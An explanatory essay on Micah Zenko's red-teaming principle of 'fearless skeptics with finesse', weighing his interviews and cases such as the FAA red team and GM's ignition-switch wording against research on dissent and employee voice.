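# "Fearless skeptics with finesse": Micah Zenko on the temperament of good red teamers

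## What Zenko's advice says and where it comes from

In red teaming, a group called the red team challenges an organization's plans, assumptions or defenses, often by taking an adversary's point of view. The people who built or defend what it attacks are the blue team. The name "red team" dates from the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Red Army. Appointing someone to disagree is a much older practice. The medieval Catholic Church had a "devil's advocate" who argued against candidates for sainthood. Today armies, intelligence agencies and drug companies use red teams, and AI developers use them to look for harmful behavior in their systems.

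Micah Zenko is an American political scientist. He was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, when Basic Books published his *Red Team: How to Succeed by Thinking Like the Enemy* in November 2015. He later became a partner at McChrystal Group. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (2025), he explains that he runs red team exercises there for companies, governments and non-profits.

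Zenko's book gives six best practices for red teams, and the third is "fearless skeptics with finesse". He wants people who will say that an organization is wrong and can get its members to listen. This is hard because the people happiest to deliver bad news are often the worst at getting others to listen.

### The premise and the three techniques

Zenko's motto is that "you can't grade your own homework". He gives two reasons, in passages from the book that readers have copied onto Goodreads' *Red Team Quotes*. People have cognitive biases, such as favoring evidence for what they already believe, and they gradually absorb their workplace's culture and their bosses' preferences. Neither problem comes from stupidity, so hiring cleverer staff will not fix it. Wing Commander Mal Craghill, in *Red Team*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, expected military readers to see themselves as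 critical thinkers already, and thought the book's success lay in persuading them otherwise.

The remedy is to have someone else look, and Zenko groups the ways of doing this into three techniques: simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses.

In a simulation, the people who would have to deal with an event work through the ways it could go wrong. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* launch in Washington in 2015, Zenko described one he had just watched at New York police headquarters, ahead of the city's marathon. Forty or fifty people had to work out what they would do if a drone appeared over a bridge on the route, or if a hundred runners fainted at mile 16. During the exercise, police commanders who had guarded the race for years learned that the organizers had alternate finish lines ready.

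A vulnerability probe tests a defense by trying to break it. At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of *Red Team* in New York, Zenko gave the example of a recent test in which government auditors with no special training tried to smuggle banned explosives and guns past screeners at six American airports. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts.

Alternative analysis is a deliberate challenge to an organization's prevailing judgment or plan. Two days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of a small unit called the Red Cell, with instructions to "piss off" senior officials. None of its first members was an expert on terrorism. Its papers skip the usual review, in which every office has to agree to the text.

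That covers a lot. Matthew Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, pointed out that the most common definition covers only one kind of alternative analysis, the kind that looks at a problem from the enemy's side. Cancian did not fault Zenko for this, but the difference matters for the third practice. An analyst who tells headquarters that its own plan is bad will almost certainly offend someone there, while one who plays the enemy need not. Zenko thinks organizations find criticism of their own plans much harder to take. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, written six months after the book came out, he observed that military commands train many intelligence analysts to think like the enemy, but no more than a handful look for flaws in the command's own campaign plan.

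### The six practices

Zenko said that the practices emerged from his interviews with more than 200 people. He was wary of the label all the same. As he recounts in *Red Team Wisdom From Experts*, the chapter opens with a warning from Gregory Fontenot, the retired colonel who directed the US Army's red team school: anyone who hears the words "best practices" should run, because the Titanic had them too. Joshua Fowler, in *Book Review*, lists the six in these words:

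1. "The boss must buy in." A senior leader has to want the red team, pay for it and let everyone else know that it matters.
2. "Outside and objective, while inside and aware." The team needs enough distance to escape the organization's habits of thought, and enough knowledge of the place to be useful.
3. "Fearless skeptics with finesse." The team needs people who doubt the accepted view, will say so to those in charge, and can say it well.
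4. "Have a big bag of tricks." Methods should vary with the problem.
5. "Be willing to hear bad news and act on it." A report that goes straight into a drawer is a waste of everyone's time.
6. "Red team just enough, but no more." Constant challenge stops an organization from getting its work done.

Most of these are instructions to the boss or choices about where the team sits and how it works. Only the third is mainly about what sort of person should be on the team.

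### What the third practice asks for

This explanation draws on Zenko's talks, interviews and articles, and on signed reviews, rather than on the chapter itself. The phrase covers both recruitment and delivery, and the reviewers emphasized different parts. In *Red Team*, a review for *Small Wars Journal*, James King read it as a rule about personality, which was to find free thinkers who are naturally skeptical. Cancian connected it with the practice before it, and with sensitivity to the organization's concerns when presenting an analysis.

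Zenko's case for skeptics is that people who work together become alike, however varied they were at the start. An organization that asks its staff to think harder will mostly get the same ideas again. According to a passage on Goodreads, the best red teamers call themselves "oddballs" and "weirdoes" and distrust authority and conventional wisdom.

Zenko also wants skeptics to give usable advice. At the Washington launch, the moderator, Jim Lindsay, asked how a senior vice president could tell a useful maverick from a crank. Zenko answered that a crank knows what is wrong but usually has no advice that anyone can use, because he doesn't understand the decision maker's deadlines, budgets and pressures. This test rather favors the vice president, since a critic can be right without offering a solution. An engineer, for example, can be right that a bridge is unsafe without knowing how to repair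 it. Zenko doesn't want skeptics to write a new plan themselves, because people grow attached to the plans they write and stop seeing what is wrong with them.

Red teamers need to be fearless to tell their bosses about their doubts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* conference call for students in early 2016, Zenko said that most people can't red team because they care too much about their careers and the impression they make. Some employees expect retaliation if they dissent, but he said more keep quiet because they think speaking up is pointless.

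If he is right about that, fearlessness can solve only part of the problem. A brave person may speak up despite the threat of retaliation, but can't make a boss read the memo. When people stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, the remedy has to come from the boss, through the first and fifth practices.

The people Zenko calls fearless tend to be very young or near the end of their careers. In New York, he described them as "people who don't know better yet, or people who don't care anymore". The stock military example is the "terminal colonel", an officer who will never make general and so has nobody left to impress. His position frees him to speak at least as much as his character does. Training may also make people more willing to speak up. Ellyn Ogden, who coordinated polio eradication for the US Agency for International Development, told Zenko that her exposure to red teaming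 had made her "more confident and bold" in raising matters with her seniors.

Finesse is the ability to deliver an unwelcome finding so that the people responsible listen and can act on it. Red teams need it because they have no authority to make anyone change a password or abandon a campaign plan, and because their findings are painful to hear. In The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, Zenko says that a red team challenges people's daily work and their relationships with each other, and can leave them demoralized.

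Part of finesse is good manners. Zenko would not let hackers present their results to chief security officers, because hackers tend to be arrogant about their abilities and dismissive of the IT staff they have just beaten. He says in nearly every talk that tests are meant to fix weaknesses, not to humiliate whoever was on duty.

But most of what he recommends is preparation:

- The team talks to the leader at the outset and finds out what the organization most needs to protect, which the leader often has not worked out.
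- It attacks with the tools that a plausible enemy would have. Defenders who lose to an elite team just say that the team was too good.
- It brings proof, such as screenshots or video.
- It hands over a short list of fixes, in order of priority and with a timeline, that the organization can afford.

Timing also matters. The CIA has tried to match the Red Cell's papers to the president's schedule, because a controversial paper on a subject that nobody in the White House is worrying about will go unread. Red teamers should avoid being the "seagull" who flies in at the last minute, fouls the plan and flies away.

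Frank Hoffman (2015), in *Friendly Fire*, a review of the book, wanted to add a seventh item to Zenko's list, an understanding of the deeply rooted culture of the organization that the red team is supporting. This would fit under finesse, but Zenko seems to have later decided that it should be a separate item, since "Know the Culture Before the Tools" is one of the five points in his 2025 article.

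### Why the qualities pull against one another

What makes people fearless often undermines their finesse. An officer who no longer cares what the generals think of him has also lost the usual reason to be tactful. Zenko is cheerful about this. He said in Washington that red teamers are "strange, almost universally" and often behave poorly with others. In his view, some should never meet the organization they examine, and an intermediary should deliver their message instead.

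Using a go-between is sensible, but it changes the advice quite a lot. If the go-between can supply the finesse, then "fearless skeptics with finesse" describes a team, and a leader no longer has to find the rare person who has all of these qualities. A tactless critic is then not necessarily a bad hire, and the fault may lie with whoever had him deliver his criticism without a go-between.

Skepticism and finesse come into conflict more slowly. To pitch a finding well, a red teamer has to know the organization's budget, its sore points and who listens to whom. People learn these things by spending time inside the organization, which is also how they pick up the assumptions they were supposed to doubt. David Priess, in Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli*, quotes Zenko's advice to look for "the undefined sweet spot between institutional capture and institutional irrelevance". Zenko's practical answer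 is to rotate people through the role so that nobody red teams forever. Analysts on the Red Cell serve for about two years before they go back to their normal jobs.

Red teamers can also be too diplomatic. If they soften a finding until nobody objects to it, they defeat the purpose of having a red team. Tenet wanted papers that would shock him, and the Red Cell could write them because it did not have to negotiate the wording with every other office.

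Zenko's best illustration of the strain is an Israeli military intelligence unit whose name, Ipcha Mistabra, means "the opposite is true". Its members have to argue against the current plan or the conventional wisdom, whatever it is. They brief generals, the parliament and the prime minister's cabinet, and have to do it tactfully enough to keep them listening. Zenko said they last two or three years in the job.

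### Where Zenko ranks it

Zenko does not treat "fearless skeptics with finesse" as the heart of his advice. When Lindsay asked in Washington for the keys to doing red teaming well, Zenko named the three practices he considered most important: the boss's support, the team's position relative to the organization, and the willingness to hear bad news and act on it. On the call with students a few months later, he cut the list to the boss's support and the willingness to hear bad news. At the New York launch, Richard Haass, the Council's president, asked Zenko what conditions he would want to see before setting up a red team. Zenko talked about the threats the organization faces, the boss again, and a clear agreement on what the team is for. He talked about the temperament of red teamers later, when Haass asked what had surprised him in his research.

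These were quick answers to live questions, and he may have been thinking of what leaders can control, since it is easier to decide to read a report than to find an oddball. Priess, working from the book's case studies, did include the right mix of "knowledgeable but skeptically inclined people" among the common elements of successful red teams. Still, Zenko left the practice out each time he shortened the list, and he was consistent about what he kept. By 2025 he was writing that leaders can train nearly anyone to be a proficient red teamer, which is hard to reconcile with a practice that seems to require finding misfits.

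## What practitioners' testimony and cases show

Zenko spent five years researching the book. By his account in *Red Team Reading List*, he read or skimmed roughly 150 books and reports, few of which dealt with red teaming directly. His claims about temperament come mostly from his 200-odd interviews. He says most of these people had never been interviewed about this work. Many were soldiers and officials whose employers discourage unsupervised interviews, or consultants with secrets to keep. So their testimony was unrehearsed, but it is hard for others to check.

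Zenko also studied at the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, known as Red Team University. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations in Washington that he had visited five times and taken the two-week course, which included a trip to an art museum to think about Mark Rothko's paintings. The school grew out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officers who had planned the ground campaign admitted that they had dismissed anyone who brought them bad news. The school was first meant to change the minds of all officers, but it gave that up and trained specialists instead.

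### Earlier advice on whom to choose

Before Zenko, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also said that red teams need unusual people. It had reviewed the Pentagon's red teams, whose record the board's chairman called "mixed at best". Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), recommends "unusually careful selection of staff" because many very talented people have the wrong temperament or motivation for the work. This was the fourth of five ingredients the report listed, and the task force thought the first, a culture that values internal criticism, might matter most.

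The task force's examples support the same conclusion. Since the early 1970s, a Navy program had looked for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. The task force attributed the program's long life to seven principles, including steady funding, competent people and freedom to criticize. The program also answered to a senior official outside submarine management who could order fixes. None of the seven principles concerns temperament, unless competence counts as temperament.

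A missile defense program asked small groups of young officers and civilians, most with recent engineering degrees, to find ways of defeating American defenses, and gave them no secret information. They built devices from commercial electronics with standard machine tools, and several of the devices worked in flight tests. The program had the right people, but the task force could not tell whether their work had much effect on it.

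The first item on Zenko's reading list was Leavenworth's own manual, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Teaming Handbook*. The 2015 version warns that "not everyone can do it". Red teamers must write and speak well and have credibility in the subject. They should explain why they are challenging a plan, offer other ways to think about the problem, and take no credit, since criticism is much harder to accept from someone "obnoxious and loud". Commanders should not staff the team with people they "can afford to give up". That last warning is hard to reconcile with Zenko's favorite example, because a busy headquarters can spare a colonel with no future.

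### Where the courage comes from

According to Zenko, the "terminal colonel," whose career has stalled, also knows everything about the institution, so his criticism is well informed. But his honesty is recent. A few years earlier he was competing to become a general and had every reason to watch his words. Zenko also interviewed a Marine lieutenant colonel who said he had won each promotion by reading his boss's mind and acting before the boss asked. That officer went on to teach red teaming at Marine Corps University, which was certainly a change of job and may also have reflected a change of character.

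Zenko's other example comes from a retired one-star officer who ran the red team at the UK Ministry of Defence. He told Zenko that the best red teamer he ever had was a 20-year-old American undergraduate who worked there for a summer. She wore no uniform, didn't know people's ranks and was about to leave. She told very senior officials things that nobody else would say, and they changed their plans for a defence white paper.

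Zenko called her "a fearless individual", but he explained her fearlessness mostly by her situation. She had no career at the ministry to damage, and the colonel had no promotion left to lose. Their courage came from having little at stake rather than from their temperament. A young civil servant with the same personality would have risked much more.

The student also lacked the credibility that the Leavenworth handbook requires, so something else must have helped persuade officials to listen to her. Her team chose its own subjects and did not clear its papers with other offices. It also turned away people who would not use the results, so the officials who heard her had probably agreed to listen before she spoke.

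Zenko warned that an organization can't count on finding someone like her. But it can copy her position by borrowing outsiders for a few months or using people who are about to retire.

Disagreement is a duty in Israel's Ipcha Mistabra unit, so a general has less reason to take it as disloyalty. A former briefer whom Zenko knows says the work still wears people out. Members' short stays are weak evidence about temperament, since Zenko found it very hard to learn about the unit. But if the work depended mainly on recruiting born contrarians, some of them might be expected to stay longer.

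American officers have tried a similar solution. In Armed Forces Journal's *Risking critique* (2007), Colonel Allen Batschelet and two majors from the 4th Infantry Division's red team complained that some officers lack the "moral fiber" to give or request honest criticism. They wanted to give a few officers the protection of a medieval court jester, who could mock a nobleman as long as he did it cleverly and in the nobleman's interest. They set up a team of three. They wrote as the division was returning to Baghdad, so they could describe their hopes for the team but not its results.

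Zenko wrote in 2016 that after every talk he gave, junior officers and officials told him they wished they could red team their own workplaces. When he followed up, none reported having done it. They may all have been timid, but unlike the colonel and the student, they also had years of promotions ahead of them.

### How red teamers get a hearing

Zenko advises red teams to use finesse even before they have found anything. In his interview with The Parallax, he described a typical first conversation with an executive, who says that quarterly profits matter most. The red team asks whether it would be worse if hackers published the customers' data, and the executive says it would be much worse. When the team asks whether that is more important than market share, the executive is no longer sure. The team then asks about hackers finding something illegal or embarrassing about the chief executive.

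Red teamers compare this to therapy. They learn what to attack, and their findings are probably harder to dismiss because the executive helped choose the target. The executive also gets a chance to spoil the test. Zenko said that clients often set the limits so narrowly that the exercise is pointless, or somebody tips off the staff.

The final list of fixes needs similar care. In Washington, a man from a community development group asked Zenko how to stop a red team from coming back with a thousand findings. Zenko replied that most senior people want to hear the three things they really need to do, and why.

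The early conversations are also supposed to separate mavericks from cranks, since a maverick uses them to learn about the decision maker's constraints. But the organization controls much of that information, so even an able critic will sound like a crank if management doesn't tell him about budgets and deadlines.

Even a well-informed critic can fail when presenting findings. The Parallax's interviewer brought up a Marine colonel, described in the book, who presented a review of the war in Afghanistan to General Stanley McChrystal. McChrystal accused the colonel of trying to tell him how to run his war. Zenko, who now works at the consulting firm that McChrystal founded, answered that presenting such findings takes "a certain skill and finesse", and conceded that nothing guarantees a hearing.

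A go-between can help here. Zenko thought even the terminal colonel might need one, since he may be unable to speak in a way that suits the institution's needs. The Defense Science Board's task force found a more formal version at the Missile Defense Agency, where the director put a prominent "white team" between red and blue teams that the agency had struggled to get to share information. The task force also doubted that ideal red teamers exist, at least for challenges to a whole organization, and thought the art was to mix people with quite different skills, which supports treating finesse as a quality of the team.

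### The red team that the FAA ignored

Bogdan Dzakovic's case suggests that a red team needs more than brave people and sound findings. Before September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw airport security in the United States, and Dzakovic served on its red team from 1995. Zenko calls him the team's head. However, a letter to the President from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, describes him as a special agent and names someone else as the manager.

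The FAA set up the red team, which had four to eight members at a time, in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. The FAA's local inspectors tested screeners by placing a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where it was easy to see, partly out of "fairness" to the airlines. The red team hid its fake bombs among other items, as a terrorist would. In Frankfurt in 1996, it got all 31 past the X-ray operators.

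In *The Paul Revere Forum*, his whistleblower statement, Dzakovic said that the team tested checkpoints at many American airports in 1998 and, at most of them, got guns and bombs through at least 85 percent of the time. He sent a memo up the chain of command to the head of the FAA that year and never received a reply. In AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, he said that team members also went to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Congress and its auditors, and that nobody did anything.

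After the attacks he filed a formal disclosure. The inspector general investigated and confirmed its main claim, that the team had reported terrible results throughout its existence and the FAA had grossly mismanaged the program. Headquarters received the reports but did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It sent airlines letters of correction but did not routinely copy the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The FAA could also fine airlines, but Zenko said arbitration cut the fines to almost nothing.

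Dzakovic believed managers had deliberately buried the findings to protect the airlines. The inspector general did not find that, and the Frankfurt test suggests why they disagreed. Dzakovic said the FAA had taken no action there. According to the inspector general, the FAA's regional manager had retrained the screeners with X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and had pressed the German government for more layers of security. Nobody told the red team about these steps. The Special Counsel was not surprised that, after years of frustration, Dzakovic concluded his superiors were intentionally ignoring the findings.

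More finesse probably would not have helped. Nothing in the Special Counsel's letter suggests that the reports were rude or unclear, and a more diplomatic memo would have gone to the same headquarters, which had no system for acting on it. The Navy's submarine program, by contrast, had an official who could order a fix.

Dzakovic also had more to lose than the colonel or the student. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) kept every former member of the red team out of its covert testing, and he complained that the agency gave him "make-work". Fearlessness looks most like a personal trait in his case, but it achieved very little before the attacks.

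The TSA promised to give screeners their results immediately, track each recommendation, and follow up on late replies. Yet in the 2015 airport tests the screeners still missed nearly everything, so a tracking system isn't enough either. It is also uncertain whether the FAA could have prevented the attacks. Dzakovic said it could have prevented them altogether, while Zenko allowed that acting on the red team's findings might not have stopped them.

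Military red teams have had similar trouble. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026), Alexandra Gerber recalls serving in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Her team doubted both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

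Gerber says that the planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no process for turning them into formal plans without an order, and no duty to show them to the commanders. She would require planners to present a red team's findings and record their reasons for rejecting them. She chose two warnings that came true, which helps her case, and she doesn't say how many others did not. Still, her complaint is about what happened after people had listened, when more tact could not have helped.

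Sometimes the organization changes the rules during the exercise. As David Priess recounts in Skeptic, the US military spent $250 million on a 2002 war game called Millennium Challenge. Within minutes, the red team overwhelmed the American fleet with low-flying aircraft and speedboats full of explosives. The organizers refloated the ships and later forbade the red team to fire at incoming transport planes and made it put its air defenses in the open.

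### Born or trained

Cancian complained that Zenko never settles whether effective red teaming is innate or something anyone can learn. Zenko praises Leavenworth for teaching it, then describes the red teamers he meets as born mavericks, or quotes them saying their way of thinking is innate. The Leavenworth handbook has the same tension. It says that critical thinking requires "training, education and tools", then warns a page later that not everyone can red team.

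Red teaming takes several abilities, and some are probably easier to teach than others. Zenko told The Parallax that some good programmers and network administrators cannot play the enemy because they have no sense of how to think maliciously. Many people can't conceive of harming their colleagues. Finesse may be more teachable. The instructors at Leavenworth's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at least, thought so, since the school's *Red Team Handbook* (2012) has a section on interpersonal skills.

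The best testimony on fearlessness comes from Ellyn Ogden, the polio eradication official, who told Zenko that red teaming "definitely changed me". It helped her imagine failures, and she began to feel an internal pressure to speak when nobody else would. The school hoped for this kind of change in character, or at least in habit. But Ogden is one person describing herself, and Zenko said in Washington that the change wears off over time. If so, people may need the right surroundings as well as the lessons.

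Priess noted that, after a decade, the school's own officials were unsure how successful they had been. Gerber reports that the Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor.

Zenko has since moved toward the view that people can learn. In 2015 he said it was hard to teach people to be different "at an industrial scale", but in 2025 he wrote about training nearly anyone. He has a commercial interest in the newer view, because red teaming is part of what he sells. He also has ten more years of practice than when he wrote the book.

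But his 2025 article describes a different activity. It recommends workshops early in a decision, with a large group from all levels of the organization, and mentions anonymous surveys as a way to learn about its culture. Leavenworth taught anonymous feedback and small-group exercises for much the same purpose. With these methods, dissent takes less courage because nobody has to stand up alone and tell a general he is wrong. Britain has moved in this direction too. The third edition of its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) concentrates on techniques that any individual or team can use, and gives less space to formal red teams. Zenko could be right that nearly anyone can do well in a workshop, even if very few could have done what the student did in her summer at the ministry.

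### What the interviews cannot show

Zenko's evidence has no comparison group. Testing whether fearless skeptics with finesse do better would require comparing them with more ordinary red teamers who faced similar bosses, and counting how often each group changed a decision. The experiments on dissent in the next section do make comparisons, though with simpler tasks. Zenko also talked mostly to current red teamers, and some others who were just as brave had presumably left. He said that mavericks "get hunted down and killed", and that officers who think differently tend to quit or miss promotion.

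Failures are also under-reported. Zenko found business the most secretive field he studied, because consultants only tell stories of success. When a project goes wrong, they blame the client. Zenko deserves credit for including Millennium Challenge and the FAA, but in both stories the people in charge are to blame.

That pattern may be accurate, or it may reflect who told the stories. A red teamer who lost his audience by being insufferable would probably also say that the boss refused to listen. If that happened, some of the failures attributed to bosses came from a lack of finesse, and the third practice matters more than the cases suggest.

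The bosses are no more reliable as witnesses. Zenko said in Washington that colonels and other senior leaders "beg people to come in and tell them what's wrong", but six months after his book came out, he wrote that officials, commanders and executives saw no benefit in hearing challenging viewpoints.

Even a red team's successes are hard to count, because a company that fixes a weakness and then suffers no attack can't tell whether the red team prevented an attack or nobody was going to attack. When The Parallax asked Zenko about this sort of benefit, he said nobody knows how to demonstrate it.

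## What research on dissent at work shows

Psychologists and management researchers have tested parts of Zenko's advice, mostly without red teams in mind. Their studies address whether a real skeptic helps more than someone playing the part, whether the wording of a criticism affects how people receive it, and what people risk by speaking up. The participants were students, managers and ordinary employees rather than appointed red teamers, so the results apply only partly to red teams.

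### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared authentic dissenters, who believe what they say, with devil's advocates, who argue against a view because someone asked them to. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people favored a small award. In some sessions a third person argued for a large one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted both kinds of dissenter to use identical words. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly prompted them to think of more support for what they already believed.

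In a follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) looked at the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. They also varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one version, the advocate held the view he had to argue. The writer Ozan Varol (2018) summarizes the research as showing that appointing a devil's advocate made little difference to original thinking, and that dissent improved the solutions only when it was not role-played.

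This is awkward for red teams because a red teamer may sincerely think that a plan is bad, but everyone in the room knows that it is his job to say so. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that one challenger frees others to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. Her experiments are about how well people think after hearing dissent, which a dissenter can improve without being right.

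*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, reports a similar result among working adults. In the experiment, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others were split, and some used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor, and real disagreement curbed this habit more than devil's advocacy did.

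Real disagreement also seems to help groups get the right answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring decision with a correct answer, which members could find only by pooling what they knew. They concluded that dissent improves decisions.

The main evidence for assigned dissent is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that past research found a similar benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan. Both methods worked better than taking an expert's advice without argument.

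Most of these findings are compatible. Nemeth's work suggests that a devil's advocate is not as good as a real dissenter, and Schwenk's suggests that one is better than nobody. They conflict over whether an appointed advocate helps at all, perhaps because making a judgment is a different task from thinking of original solutions. A leader who can't find a real dissenter should probably still appoint a devil's advocate.

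*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved a group's risk predictions under some conditions. It also cites research showing that people struggle to argue points they don't believe, and often do it superficially. Nemeth's scripts removed the problem of weak arguments, so the gap between real and assigned dissenters may be wider in an ordinary meeting than in her laboratory.

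For red teams, sincerity matters most in alternative analysis, where they have only their argument to offer. It matters much less in a vulnerability probe, because a tester who gets a fake bomb past the screeners has exposed a weakness regardless of what the tester believes.

These experiments also don't show that Zenko's "oddballs" make better critics. The researchers varied people's opinions on a single question and did not select anyone for a skeptical temperament. Their results support finding a critic who thinks the plan at hand is bad. Someone who objects to everything might have less effect, if colleagues start to treat the objections as a performance.

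### Directness and politeness

Researchers use the term "employee voice" for raising problems or suggestions with people who could act on them. *Say it as it is* (2019), by Lam, Lee and Sui, examines whether employees should be explicit with their managers or rely on questions and hints. Managers may feel threatened by direct criticism, but a hint may leave them unsure what is wrong.

CMA's *How Employees Can Speak Up and Have Their Voices Heard* reports that direct suggestions won more support in all three studies it covers. The effect was stronger when the speaker was credible in an experiment and a field study in the United States, and when the speaker was polite in a field study in China. Each field study took place at one company, so the difference may have more to do with the companies than the countries. The field studies also show only a correlation between directness and support.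 An earlier summary of the research, *Say what you need to say*, adds that managers were more likely to support employees they found credible, even direct and impolite ones.

An invented example shows the difference between manners and clarity. Suppose that a red team tests a hospital's security and gets into the drug storeroom. It could report this in three ways:

- Bluntly: "Your guards are useless. We got into the drug storeroom nine times out of ten with a copied badge. Put a keypad on the door."
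- Vaguely: "There may be opportunities to enhance access arrangements in certain clinical areas."
- Directly but politely: "We got into the drug storeroom nine times out of ten with a copied badge. The guards followed their instructions, which don't mention copied badges. We recommend putting a keypad on the door."

The blunt and polite reports contain the same facts and the same fix. The vague report would offend nobody, but a manager could read it without learning that a thief can walk in and take the drugs. If the findings of Lam and his colleagues apply here, the direct but polite report should do best, though a team with a strong reputation might get away with the blunt one.

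There is some evidence against directness. In two experiments reported in *Employee Voice and Recipients' Appraisals/Reactions* (Jung, 2014), tentative wording won more support than assertive wording because people found it less threatening and more constructive. Tentative wording improved how constructive a message seemed more for warnings than for suggestions, and red teams mostly deliver warnings. Assertive peers also made people feel that their freedom to decide was threatened more readily than assertive subordinates did. That is a concern for red teamers, who usually work outside the chain of command.

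But being direct is slightly different from being assertive. The hospital's red team can say exactly which door it opened and still be tentative about what the hospital should do.

Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. They found that managers were more receptive to ideas phrased as questions and to humble employees. Managers felt more threatened when someone spoke up in public or went over others' heads. They also accepted suggestions for improvement more readily than warnings. These findings support much of what Zenko says about finesse, including his insistence on bringing fixes.

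However, Nieberle and Fladerer criticize how researchers measure success. The most common questionnaire asks managers whether they find a comment valuable and whether they would take it to their own supervisors, so it mixes what managers think with what they intend to do. A high score doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem or that the criticism was right.

In a study of 55 leaders and 214 employees, MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that leaders took more interest in warnings from high-ranking people they were not close to. Leaders may listen to Zenko's "terminal colonel" partly for this reason, regardless of his manners.

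### How General Motors softened its warnings

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and stall the engine, disabling the power steering and airbags. The company took 11 years to act on the problem, which affected about 2.6 million cars. The lawyer Anton Valukas led an inquiry for GM. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, the inquiry involved more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents. Zenko put Valukas's report among his twelve favorite red team books and reports.

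GM used plain words at first. In February 2005, it notified dealers that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident, and it used the word "stall" in the notice, according to an extract from the report posted by the Center for Auto Safety (2016). That December, GM sent dealers and regulators a service bulletin on the same problem. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that the word was in a draft of the bulletin but not in the final version. Citing the report, the World Socialist Web Site (2014) noted that a mechanic then had to use a search term other than "stall" to find the bulletin in GM's database.

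A 2008 GM slide presentation taught employees how to write about safety. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* lists some of the substitutions it taught: "issue, condition, matter" for "problem", and "does not perform to design" for "defect". The slides came more than two years after the bulletin, so they can't have influenced its wording, but they suggest that the habit had become policy.

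GM's employees avoided these words because they could attract regulators' attention. A red team softens its wording to get attention, but the effect on the reader can be the same. Finesse should change how a report treats the people responsible, but not the words someone needs to find the problem or understand how serious it is.

Plainer wording might not have led to a much earlier recall. A Senate Commerce Committee document on the inquiry also blames poor management, tangled committees and employees who did not understand how GM's own cars worked. GM's staff realized that the switch had changed only after an outside expert took some switches apart and compared them. The expert was working for a plaintiff's lawyer and so had a strong reason to look for GM's mistakes. Even then, GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt, one of the affected models.

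The Center for Auto Safety (2014) complained in a letter that Valukas's report left out key documents about stalling and misstated others.

### What speaking up costs

Valukas's report also describes an employee who was reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so. Employees have some reason to worry about this. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenged existing policies with those who supported them, in three studies summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. In data from 281 restaurants, managers more often rated the challengers as poor performers. In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals who read about an employee rated a challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job than a supporter, and were less likely to accept the challenger's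 ideas. An exercise in which 51 teams of undergraduates planned supplies for a chain of bookstores gave similar results.

The restaurant data alone could mean that poor performers complain more, but the experiment makes that explanation less likely. A bigger limitation is that Burris compared challengers with supporters rather than with people who kept quiet. His results show that employees benefit more from agreeing with the boss than from challenging him, but they might not benefit at all from staying silent. Nieberle and Fladerer found that, in most studies, managers gave better performance ratings to employees who spoke up.

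More recent research suggests a way to reduce the penalty for dissent. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two studies by Troy Smith and colleagues, one of 315 pairs of leaders and employees in China and one of 528 American adults who imagined being a corporate leader. In both, leaders saw challengers as threats and gave them less power. But they did not feel threatened by challengers who also helped them a lot, for example with a heavy workload.

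Finesse may therefore depend on what a critic has done for the boss before the meeting as well as on what he says in it. An outside red team has few chances to share anyone's workload, although a short list of affordable fixes may earn some of the same goodwill. An outsider also needs that goodwill less, because the boss he criticizes usually doesn't write his performance review.

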